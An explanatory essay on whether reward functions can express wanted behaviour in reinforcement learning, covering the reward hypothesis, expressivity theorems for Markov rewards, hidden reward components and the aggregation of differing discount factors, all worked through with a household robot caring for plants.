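# Can a reward function represent the behaviour we want when parts of the reward are hidden?

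## Reward functions, behaviour, and the ways a reward can be hidden

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to shape the answers of large language models. In each case, people have a behaviour in mind and either write a function that assigns rewards or fit one to data. They assume that some reward function exists under which the wanted behaviour earns the most reward, and that they can find it. This assumption seems safe for a board game, but less safe when the value of an action depends on things that happened long before, or when the agent, its designer or the person grading it cannot see everything that matters.

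### A robot and a houseplant

Suppose a robot looks after one plant. Each morning the soil is dry or moist, and the robot either waters it or waits. The soil is moist the next morning if the robot waters and dry if it waits. Watering dry soil earns a reward of 1, watering moist soil earns −1 because it harms the roots, and waiting earns 0.

A complete Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state comes next (in general with probabilities), and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Similarly, a Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action, and the next state.

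A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. In general, it can depend on everything that has happened so far. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call a policy memoryless if it depends only on the current state. The robot has four non-random memoryless policies, since it has two options in each of two states.

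One run of the robot produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the soil starts dry. Over three mornings, watering, waiting, then watering again gives a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81, while watering twice and then waiting gives 1 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.1. The value of a policy is its expected return from the starting state. Over an endless run, watering only when the soil is dry has a value of about 5.26, never watering has a value of 0, and watering every day has a value of −8. Watering only when the soil is dry is the optimal policy, and it needs no memory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that an optimal memoryless policy exists as long as the transitions and the reward are both Markov and neither changes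 over time. This guarantee no longer holds when the reward depends on earlier events.

A robot with a camera instead of a moisture probe may see dry soil while the roots sit in water, so its observation no longer determines the state. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Memory helps because a robot with a record of yesterday's watering can guess the condition of the roots better than one with only today's picture. A common way to represent such guesses is a belief state, the probabilities that the agent assigns to the hidden states given what it has observed.

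So far a designer has supplied the rewards. They can also come from people's comparisons. Show the plant's owner two runs and ask which was better. The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference in return into a chance of preferring one run to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B))

The returns of the two three-morning runs differ by 1.71, so the model predicts that the owner picks the better run about 85% of the time. Adding 100 to both returns leaves this prediction unchanged, so comparisons cannot show the absolute level of a return. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons and then use it to train a policy.

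### The reward hypothesis

The assumption behind this is called the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

Researchers disagree about whether the reward hypothesis is true. Skalse and Abate reject it in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, citing tasks that combine several objectives, avoid risk or concern what remains possible. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) instead work out which goals it holds for. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is the record of observations and actions up to some point. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step,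 can reproduce those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on expected utility in the 1940s. Completeness requires a verdict, if only indifference, on every pair of options. Transitivity forbids cycles. Independence says that mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome cannot reverse the preference between them. Continuity says that for a best, a middling and a worst option, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one. Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about time. Put the same step t in front of two histories, and the gap in value between them must shrink by a factor γ(t) that depends on that step alone (or stay as it was, if the factor is 1). The value of a history then unrolls one step at a time:

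u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Nobody will object to these axioms for a houseplant, but they rule out some larger goals. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that completeness excludes any goal whose holder regards two goods, such as happiness and justice, as incomparable, and that independence excludes goals that are sensitive to risk. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts these exclusions, knowingly or not. The time axiom is needed specifically for the Markov property. Without it, the other four axioms still guarantee a reward, but computing that reward may require remembering the complete history.

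### What it can mean to represent a behaviour

A reward of "7" has meaning only through the preferences it stands for, as Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Doubling every reward in the plant example, for instance, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So a claim that a reward represents a behaviour is incomplete unless it specifies which judgements the reward has to reproduce.

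Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) make this precise in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by separating the task the designer has in mind from the reward used to convey it to the agent. A task can take several forms, and each requires something different of the reward.

| The designer specifies | The reward must give | With the plant |
|---|---|---|
| One policy | the highest value to that policy | Water when dry, wait when moist |
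| A set of acceptable policies | equal and highest value to all of them, less to every other policy | Water when dry; either action will do when moist |
| An ordering of policies | values in the same order | Watering only dry soil beats never watering, which beats watering daily |
| An ordering of trajectories | returns in the same order | Water, wait, water beats water, water, wait |

The orderings may be partial, so the designer can leave some pairs unranked.

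It is useful to specify more than the best policy because agents in training, and often afterwards, are not optimal. Abel and colleagues use the example of a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best route, but it doesn't distinguish between an agent that walks straight into the fire and one that never leaves the start. Similarly, an owner who specifies only the best watering policy has not said whether a half-trained robot should err towards too little water or too much.

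### Any single policy can be made optimal

If the task is a single deterministic, memoryless policy π*, a suitable reward always exists. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe one that gives the agent +1 whenever it takes the action π* prescribes in the current state, and −1 for any other action.

An agent that follows π* receives +1 at every step, which is the maximum reward. With γ = 0.9, its return is 10 from any starting state. A single departure at step t lowers the return by 2 × 0.9^t, and the agent can't make up the loss later because the later steps already give the maximum reward. The designer does not need to know how the environment behaves to define this reward.

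No reward function can make a policy that flips a coin between two actions the only optimal one, because whenever a mixture is optimal, each action in it is optimal as well. The recipe also cannot rank a policy above one that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. Suppose the soil starts dry and the wanted policy is never to water. The soil then stays dry, so "wait when dry, water when moist" produces the same behaviour and also earns 10. Abel and colleagues count such a case as a task that reward cannot express. Bowling and colleagues answer that nobody should prefer one policy to another if their histories are identical. Their answer is the stronger one for a designer who cares about what happens to the plant. But Abel and colleagues' objection matters again if somebody may one day switch the robot on in front of a moist pot, where the two policies would act differently.

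The larger problem with the recipe is that it settles very little, because the designer must already know the right action in every state to write the reward down. This is easy with two states, but in chess it would mean knowing the right move in every position, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve. A reward for winning is useful because a person can recognise a win without knowing how to get one. Bowling and colleagues make the general point that if a goal is defined as a behaviour, the only computation left to the agent is to execute the policy or re-express it in another form.

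The recipe also doesn't rank suboptimal policies sensibly. In the plant example, let π* be "water when dry, wait when moist". Under the recipe's reward, watering every day earns +1 on the first morning and −1 every morning after, for a value of −8. Never watering earns −1 every morning, for a value of −10. The original reward has the same optimal policy but ranks these two failures in the opposite order, with never watering at 0 and watering daily at −8.

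For Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is only a wanted policy of this kind, the hypothesis is true. If a goal must also specify how good every other behaviour is, a plain sum of rewards suffices only under an extra condition on the preferences, which they call additivity. Additivity implies that each part of a trajectory can be improved without regard to the rest. A Markov reward can fail even when the goal is only a set of acceptable policies. With just two states, there can be a set for which no Markov reward makes every policy in the set optimal and no others.

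### Four places where part of a reward can hide

The true reward is the function that expresses what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the function the agent trains on. A hidden reward component is a term of the true reward that some person or part of the set-up leaves out or cannot observe.

A reward can be hidden in past events. Suppose the robot also handles fertiliser, and the owner wants no watering on the day after a dose. The state records only whether the soil is dry or moist, so two mornings can have the same state but call for different rewards. The reward is non-Markovian because it depends on a past event that the current state does not record. Nobody has overlooked anything, and the designer can make the reward Markov again by adding "fertilised yesterday" to the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this kind of fix for goals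 that memoryless preferences cannot capture.

Part of the reward can be hidden from the agent. Suppose the true reward includes a heavy penalty for root rot, which starts below the surface, where the robot's camera cannot reach. The owner sometimes lifts the plant out of its pot and so knows about the rot, but the robot has no such evidence. Bowling and colleagues allow for this and distinguish a subjective case, in which the agent can compute its reward from its own observations, from an objective case, in which the reward comes from a designer who may observe more than the agent does. In the objective case, the agent may receive a number without seeing what it is based on. In harsher versions of the problem, it does not receive the number either.

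Part of the reward can be hidden in the sense that the designer's proxy omits it. Suppose the designer wrote rewards for the soil but forgot the wooden floor under the pot. A robot that lets the pot overflow then loses no reward. Both the robot and the owner can see the puddle, but no term of the reward function refers to it. Such gaps aren't always careless. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Michael Littman and others on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor, and a designer who cannot price a harm is likely to leave it out.

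*From the evaluator.* The owner goes on holiday and rates the robot from a daily photograph of the leaves. The owner would mark the robot down for a puddle on the floor, but the floor is outside the frame. Two runs that produce the same photograph therefore get the same rating, even if only one leaves a puddle. If a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to these ratings, the fitted reward measures how the plant looks in photographs, and rating more photographs of the same kind will not fix this.

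These cases can overlap, but fixing one does little to fix another. For example, giving the robot a better memory will not add a missing floor to the reward function, and putting a moisture probe at the roots will not help an owner who sees only the leaves.

### Existence, learning and training

People who ask whether a reward can capture what they want often conflate three questions: whether a suitable reward function exists, whether anyone can learn it from the available evidence, and whether training on it produces the desired behaviour.

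The ±1 recipe proves that a suitable reward exists, but it doesn't show how to recover an unknown reward from evidence, which is much harder. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) measures how much freedom remains in the reward after an observer has seen one policy in full, in a known environment where the policy visits every state. If the observer assumes only that the policy is optimal, the set of compatible rewards has one dimension for each state–action pair. The plant example has four such pairs, so the set has four dimensions, as many as there are numbers in the reward. Watching the ideal waterer therefore rules out some combinations of those numbers but fixes none of them, and a reward of zero everywhere also fits. Two common models assume instead that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, but not always the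 best one. Under those models, the set has only one dimension per state, or two for the plant.

The remaining freedom in choosing a reward does harm when circumstances change. If the robot's moisture probe fails and the robot has no memory, it has to do the same thing every morning. The original reward then favours never watering, while the ±1 reward favours watering daily. Before the fault, nobody could have told the two rewards apart by watching optimal behaviour.

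Even when a reward favours the policy we want, the training algorithm may fail to find that policy. *MLREF* (2026) uses a formulation of reward design that takes this into account. It has an environment, a set of candidate rewards, a training algorithm and a separate measure of how well a policy does the task. A candidate reward is good if the policy that the algorithm reaches with it scores well on that measure. By this standard, a proxy can be better than the true reward. A reward given to the robot once a year, if the plant is still alive, may match the owner's wishes exactly, but it provides only one number as feedback on 365 decisions. A daily reward for moist soil matches those wishes less closely but would probably train the robot much better. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that reward can both define the task and provide a trail of "bread crumbs" towards it, and they restrict their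 theorems to the first role.

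## A two-state task that no state-based reward can express

Suppose the plant's owner buys a second plant and wants to compare two fertilisers. The robot alternates daily between the plant on the windowsill and the plant on the shelf, and each day it gives that day's plant either fertiliser 1 or fertiliser 2. For the comparison to work, each plant must get the same fertiliser every time, and the two plants must get different ones. The owner does not mind which plant gets which.

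This is a version of a task that Abel and colleagues liken to XOR ("exclusive or"), the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Here the state is the plant in front of the robot. The policy π12 gives fertiliser 1 to the windowsill plant and fertiliser 2 to the shelf plant, and the names of the other three policies follow the same pattern. The acceptable policies are π12 and π21, and the unacceptable ones are π11 and π22.

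The robot's choice has no effect on which plant comes next, so the value of a policy splits into one part for each plant:

V(ij) = w₀ · r(windowsill, i) + w₁ · r(shelf, j)

The weights w₀ and w₁ are the discounted numbers of visits to the two plants. If γ is 0.9 and the robot starts at the windowsill, w₀ is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 5.26 and w₁ is 0.9 + 0.729 + … = 4.74. Now add up the values of the two acceptable policies. Each of the four possible rewards appears once, with its weight. The same is true of the two unacceptable policies, so

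V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22)

Suppose a Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, with value M. The left side is then 2M. Neither V(11) nor V(22) can exceed M, the highest value, so both must equal M. Any Markov reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the two unacceptable ones optimal too.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for using fertiliser 1 on the windowsill, 1 for using fertiliser 2 on the shelf, and 0 otherwise. Then π12 earns 10, but π21, which the owner likes just as much, earns 0, less than both π11 (5.26) and π22 (4.74). If the owner tries to fix this by also giving 1 for the opposite arrangement, every policy earns 10.

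A Markov reward scores each choice on its own, but whether fertiliser 2 is a good choice on the shelf depends on what the robot does at the windowsill. Bowling and colleagues call this an entailment failure and attribute it to a violation of their axiom about time. Changing the discount factor or the order of the visits does not help. Abel and colleagues state that no Markov reward can express the XOR task, whatever the discount factor or transition function, even if the action affects what comes next. The owner can solve the problem by giving the robot memory, since a robot whose state includes its earlier choice can be rewarded for sticking to it.

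### Which sets of policies a reward can single out

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a general test for whether a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward. A set passes if and only if each state can be given a list of one or more allowed actions so that the set consists of all the policies that stick to these lists. One such reward is 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other.

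The fertiliser task fails the test. Each fertiliser is used on the windowsill in one acceptable policy and on the shelf in the other, so both fertilisers must be on both lists. But those lists also allow π11 and π22. Four deterministic policies form 15 non-empty sets, and only nine of these can be specified by such lists.

In a larger example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid is told to always move in the same direction. Its state is its position, and four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. If a reward function makes all four optimal, every direction is optimal in every square, so an agent that zigzags at random earns just as much reward. This task is closer to an instruction that somebody might really give, which is a reason to doubt that inexpressible tasks are only mathematical curiosities.

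The never-watered plant was a weaker case because the two policies that the reward must separate differ only in a state the agent never reaches. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) excludes such tasks as inconsistent. This objection does not apply to the fertiliser task, because its four policies lead to four different histories and the owner has a good reason to prefer two of them.

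### Equally good, or merely good enough

So far, both acceptable policies have had to be optimal, which Abel and colleagues call the "equal" criterion. Their looser "range" criterion lets the acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

Suppose the owner drops the comparison and only wants the robot to use fertiliser 1 on at least one plant, perhaps because using fertiliser 2 every day stains the carpet. Then π11, π12 and π21 are all acceptable. A reward of 1 for each use of fertiliser 1 gives them values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and gives π22 a value of 0, which satisfies the range criterion. No reward can satisfy the equal criterion. π11 and π12 tie only if the choice on the shelf doesn't affect the value, and π11 and π21 tie only if the choice on the windowsill doesn't affect it. If both ties hold, neither choice affects the value, so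 π22 ties with the other three.

Under the range criterion, an owner who is indifferent between the three acceptable policies ends up with a reward that favours one of them, and a robot that learns to maximise this reward will settle on π11. This does no harm if the owner does not care which of the three the robot follows, but the reward is wrong if the owner wanted the robot to treat them alike, for example so that it would switch freely when one fertiliser ran low.

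The XOR task is still inexpressible under the looser range criterion. If both good policies had higher values than both bad ones, V(12) + V(21) would exceed V(11) + V(22), but the two sums are always equal. In the fertiliser example, the range criterion raises the number of expressible sets from 9 to 13 out of 15. The XOR set and its mirror image, in which both plants must get the same fertiliser, remain inexpressible.

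### What the theorem claims

Abel and colleagues' main negative result, Theorem 4.1, covers three kinds of task: sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies and orderings of trajectories. For each kind, "there exist (E, T) pairs for which no reward function realizes T in E". Here E is an environment (an MDP without its reward), T is a task, and the reward function is Markov and deterministic.

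The XOR task proves all three parts. It is a set of acceptable policies, and such a set is also a policy ordering with two ranks, so the task covers both of those parts. For trajectories, the robot's first two days are enough. They have four possible records, and the owner prefers the two in which the fertilisers differ. The returns satisfy the same equation as before, with weights of 1 and γ, so the two good records cannot both have higher returns than the two bad ones.

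The original theorem shows only that some tasks are inexpressible in some environments. It does not show how common these cases are, or that every environment has one. Abel and Ho later restate the theorem informally as a stronger claim, that in any finite environment some set of acceptable policies is inexpressible. Taken literally, this is false. In an environment with only one state, a policy is a single choice of action, and a designer can express any set of policies by rewarding the actions in it. Abel and colleagues do suspect that inexpressible tasks exist whenever there are at least two states and two actions, and the proof behind their algorithm supports this.

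### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

An impossibility theorem is of limited use to a designer with a particular task, so Abel and colleagues also provide a procedure for checking individual tasks. It takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities.

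The unknowns are the rewards, one for each state-action pair. The first step is to compute each relevant policy's visitation distribution, which is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. For the fertiliser task with γ = 0.9, the distributions are as follows.

| Policy | Windowsill, fertiliser 1 | Windowsill, fertiliser 2 | Shelf, fertiliser 1 | Shelf, fertiliser 2 |
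|---|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| π12 | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| π21 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| π22 | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The value of a policy is the sum of the numbers in its row, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. This short sum covers an endless run of behaviour and is linear in the unknown rewards.

Next, the procedure lists the "fringe", which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable one in exactly one state. Equality constraints require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and inequality constraints require every fringe policy's value to be lower by at least ε. The linear program then finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, those rewards express the task, and otherwise no Markov reward does.

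In the fertiliser task, both unacceptable policies are on the fringe. The inequality constraints are V(11) + ε ≤ V(12) and V(22) + ε ≤ V(21), where the right-hand sides are equal. Adding them gives

V(11) + V(22) + 2ε ≤ V(12) + V(21)

The values on the two sides have the same sum, so ε cannot be more than 0 and the procedure reports failure. If the task were "fertiliser 1 on the windowsill, either one on the shelf", the procedure would succeed, for example with a reward of 1 for fertiliser 1 on the windowsill and 0 for everything else.

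Checking only the fringe is enough because of the policy-improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state makes it at least as good from every starting point and better from at least one. Repeating such changes eventually leads to an optimal policy. Suppose the rewards satisfy all the constraints. A path of improvements that starts at an acceptable policy cannot leave the acceptable set, because its first step outside would land on the fringe, where every policy is worse. So the optimal policy is in the set. A path that starts at an unacceptable policy must therefore enter the set at some point, and the last policy before it enters is on the fringe. The starting policy is no better than that fringe policy, so it is worse than every acceptable one.

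This argument implies that any acceptable policy in an expressible set can be turned into any other by changing one state's action at a time, without leaving the set. The XOR task fails this test because π12 and π21 differ in both states, and both routes between them pass through an unacceptable policy. Any set of just two policies that differ in more than one state also fails, whatever the transitions and under either criterion. Abel and Ho's stronger statement is therefore true of every environment in which the agent has a real choice of action in at least two states.

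The procedure does not need a fringe for orderings of policies or trajectories, because each comparison becomes one constraint. In every case the running time is polynomial in the size of the input, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. But the input includes the designer's list of policies. An environment with 20 states and two actions has more than a million deterministic policies, and a designer who wanted to rank them all would have to list every one in order. The procedure also needs the exact transition probabilities.

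Miura explains the linear program geometrically, with each row of the table as a point in space. A single reward with a pass mark can separate the acceptable policies from the rest if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable points equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones. In the XOR task, π12 and π21 have the same midpoint as π11 and π22.

Miura also shows that two rewards together can express the XOR task, which one reward cannot. In his solution, each use of the second action adds 1 to one running score and subtracts 1 from another. A policy is acceptable if the first score is at least 2 and the second is at least −8. For the robot, the discounted uses of fertiliser 2 must therefore add up to between 2 and 8. The totals are 4.74 for π12 and 5.26 for π21, which pass, and 0 for π11 and 10 for π22, which do not. Miura proves that rewards with minimum scores can express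 any consistent set of deterministic policies, although this may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. The agent must then meet a list of limits instead of maximising one quantity, and the usual learning algorithms are not designed for that.

The trade-off seems general. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy orderings each can produce. They find none that is both among the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

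### When only a few reward values are available

The linear program may return any real number as a reward, but many designers would prefer simpler rewards, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Abel and colleagues prove that this restriction makes the design problem much harder, because it is NP-hard to decide whether any assignment of zeros and ones to states satisfies a given list of comparisons between policies. Computer scientists know of no efficient method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, and most believe none exists.

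The proof translates logic puzzles called monotone 3-SAT into reward design. In each puzzle, the solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or z", holds. The corresponding environment has one decision. Each action leads at random to one of several final states, so its value is the average reward of those states. Each variable gets two final states, "true" and "false", and an action that leads to each with probability one half. The task requires this action to be worth more than 0 and less than 1. Rewards can only be 0 or 1, so the designer must give 1 to one of the two states and 0 to the other, which sets the variable. The clause "x or y or z" becomes an action that leads to the three "true" states with equal probability and must be worth more than 0, so at least one of the three variables must be true. An efficient method for designing such rewards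 would therefore also solve the puzzles efficiently.

The result concerns the worst case, so rewards of 0 and 1 can still be easy to design for some tasks. If the task is to reach a goal square, for example, a reward of 1 on that square is enough.

### One task in several environments

Designers often want a reward to work in more than one environment, for instance in a simulator and then in a house. Abel and colleagues show that their procedure extends to this case. The designer combines the constraints from every environment into one linear program, and solving it either produces a reward that works in all of them or shows that none exists.

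Even when every environment has a suitable reward, there may be no single reward that suits them all (Theorem 4.7). The proof uses two environments with the same three states and two actions. From the start, the agent moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In environment X, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In environment Y, the effects are reversed. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In X, an agent that does this ends up in state 1 and stays there, so a reward of 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2 expresses the task. In Y, the same agent ends up in state 2 and stays there, so the signs have to be swapped, and no single reward for being in a state can express the task in both environments.

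Abel and colleagues conclude that a designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. Their example gives limited support for this, because it allows the reward to depend only on the state. If the reward could also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for taking action 1 in state 1 or action 2 in state 2 would work in both environments. Abel and colleagues note this restriction and suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on more than the state.

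They are right about orderings of policies, as the fertiliser task shows. Suppose the owner now ranks π11 first, π12 and π21 equal second, and π22 last. Let a be the extra reward for fertiliser 1 over fertiliser 2 on the windowsill, and b the extra reward on the shelf. Both must be positive, and the tie requires w₀a = w₁b. When the robot alternates between the plants, b has to be 1.11 times a. Suppose that in a second house the robot visits the windowsill on the first day and the shelf every day after. The weights are then 1 and 9, and b has to be 0.11 times a. Each house has a suitable reward, but no reward based on states and actions suits both. The tie causes this, because it holds only if the rewards exactly offset how often the robot visits each plant.

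### How often rewards fail in random environments

The theorem proves only that inexpressible tasks exist. To gauge how common they are, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, unless they were varying one of these. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the linear program on each set. They varied the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another, which they call the spread.

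In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. Clearly more sets were expressible under the range criterion than under the equal criterion, and larger sets were harder to express than smaller ones. Expressibility fell most strikingly as the spread increased. To control the spread, the researchers started from one reference policy and made others by changing its action in each state with a fixed probability. If that probability is zero, the set contains only the reference policy, which a reward can always make optimal if the agent can reach every state. As changes become more likely, the acceptable policies more often imply other policies that the task forbids.

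These environments are tiny, and the authors warn that the trends are probably specific to the ones they chose. The warning matters most for the discount factor and the randomness of transitions, where no theorem predicts the direction of the trend. The effect of spread is more certain because it follows from the proof about the fringe. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, and each differs from only eight of the other 80 in a single state. If two different policies are chosen at random as the only acceptable ones, the chance that a Markov reward can express the set is therefore at most 10%, whatever the transitions. With six states, the limit is 1.6%.

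People don't choose tasks by picking policies at random, so these low figures don't mean that Markov rewards fail at most of the tasks people care about. The instruction "water when dry, and do as you like when moist" describes a set of policies that passes Skalse and Abate's test. Many ordinary instructions have this form, though others, such as keeping to one direction, do not. Estimating how often real tasks are inexpressible would take a collection of tasks that people want done. The experiment does show that a designer who lists a few quite different policies as the only acceptable ones should expect trouble expressing the task with a Markov reward, even in a very small world.

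The researchers also tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the linear program produced. They used the grid with the goal and the fire, a textbook example that measures four squares by three and contains a wall. The agent slips 35% of the time, moving at right angles to the direction it chose. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent steers at a right angle to its route and waits for a slip to move it forward. The agent learned through Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. It trained for 250 episodes of ten steps, and the researchers repeated the run 50 times.

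With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and levelled off slightly short of a perfect match. The comparison favours the designed reward, because the score measured how closely the agent's behaviour matched the two cautious policies, which the usual reward was never meant to produce. Abel and colleagues say that neither reward is necessarily better, as the two convey different objectives. The test does show that a reward computed only to get the values right can also be easy to learn from, at least in a world of this size. But the researchers needed the slip probabilities to compute it and, as with the ±1 recipe, had to know the wanted behaviour in advance.

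## Serving two people who discount the future differently

The plant's owner, Alice, now shares the robot with her husband, Bob. On some days the robot has a free hour and can do one of two jobs. Option A is to repot Alice's fern, which is worth 1 to her and nothing to Bob. Option B is to clean Bob's bicycle, which is worth 3 to him and nothing to Alice. Alice's discount factor is 0.9 per day and Bob's is 0.5, so Bob cares much less than Alice about what happens later in the week. The robot gives them equal weight and adds up what each option is worth to them.

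If the free hour is today, option B is worth 3 and option A is worth 1, so the robot cleans the bicycle. If the robot is instead planning today, on day 0, for a free hour on day 3, option A is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and option B is worth 3 × 0.5³ = 0.375, so it plans to repot the fern. But if it resets to equal weights on day 3, option B is again worth more, and the robot abandons its plan and cleans the bicycle even though it has learned nothing new.

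A robot that keeps to its plan must rank B above A on day 0 and A above B on day 3, although the choice looks the same on both days. No fixed pair of rewards for the two jobs can produce both rankings. A different joint discount factor doesn't help, because it shrinks both rewards equally. The reward has to depend on elapsed time, which the robot's state does not record.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how badly this inconsistency can affect even a single person. Each day the person either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00 and working forever is worth 3.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, while playing twice and then working forever is worth 3.18. The best of these plans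 is therefore to play today and work from tomorrow. But the same calculation tomorrow again favours playing first, so the person keeps putting off work and ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four.

### Why the couple cannot share one Markov reward

Pitis proves that the problem is general. (A workshop version, written with Duncan Bailey and Jimmy Ba, appeared in 2022.) His theorem concerns preferences between prospects, where a prospect is the random future that results from following some policy from some state. He assumes the following:

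- Each person's preferences, and the joint preferences, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- They are also dynamically consistent, which means that today's ranking of plans for tomorrow is the same as tomorrow's ranking.
- If every person is indifferent between two prospects, the joint preferences are indifferent too. This is called Pareto indifference.
- The method of combining preferences works for any individual preferences, and each person has some influence on the result.

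As long as there are three different policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, no joint preferences satisfy all these conditions.

The proof computes the same quantity in two ways. By John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, the first and third conditions force the joint value to be a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights in every state. Dynamic consistency forces the joint value to have its own discount factor, γ. If two plans for tomorrow differ only in what they give Alice, discounting to today multiplies the difference in value by 0.9 under her own discount factor and by γ under the joint one, so γ must be 0.9. The same argument for two plans that differ only in what they give Bob shows that γ must be 0.5. If no two plans leave one of the people exactly indifferent, Pitis mixes a plan that person likes more with one they like less until they are indifferent between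 the mixture and a third plan. This is why he needs three policies.

Pareto indifference is a weak condition. Pitis chose it over the more familiar rule that the group must prefer whatever everyone prefers, because he wanted to allow joint preferences that go against a sociopath's. The contradiction disappears if everyone has the same discount factor. Pitis asks whether there is an "objective" time preference that an agent should attribute to everyone it serves, but leaves the question open. Applying one to Alice and Bob would mean overruling at least one of them about how much next week matters.

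### One extra number per person

None of these conditions mentions the Markov property. It enters through the assumption that joint preferences between futures do not depend on how the agent reached its current state. Pitis drops this assumption and lets the weights depend on history. Each person gets a factor y, which starts at 1 and changes after every step:

new y = old y × (that person's discount factor) / (joint discount factor)

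The agent multiplies each person's reward by that person's current factor. If the joint discount factor is 0.9, Alice's factor stays at 1 and Bob's falls.

| Day | A, seen from day 0 | B, seen from day 0 | Bob's factor | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.556 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.375 | 0.171 | 1 | 0.51 |

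On each day, the rewards in the last two columns favour the same option as the plan made on day 0. They are Markov again once the state includes the factors, which adds one number to the state per person. Storing the whole history would also work, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. For Alice and Bob, a clock would be enough, because their discounting depends only on how much time has passed. The factors are needed when discounting also depends on what the agent does.

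The theorem does not determine the joint discount factor. If it were 0.5, Bob's factor would stay at 1 and Alice's would be multiplied by 1.8 each day, but the robot would make the same choices. The joint factor matters only for comparing futures that start from different pasts. Pitis calls the choice of its value a normative question and warns against picking whatever seems to work.

A larger worry is that consistency disadvantages Bob. The robot began with equal weights, but after ten days it will clean the bicycle only if doing so is worth 357 times as much to Bob as the fern is to Alice. On day 10 Bob cares about that day as much as Alice does, but the robot still acts on the preferences he had on day 0, when day 10 was far away. If the couple had started the robot on day 10, he would have had equal weight. Economists call this a dictatorship of the first period, and Pitis considers it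 a strong case against applying dynamic consistency over long horizons.

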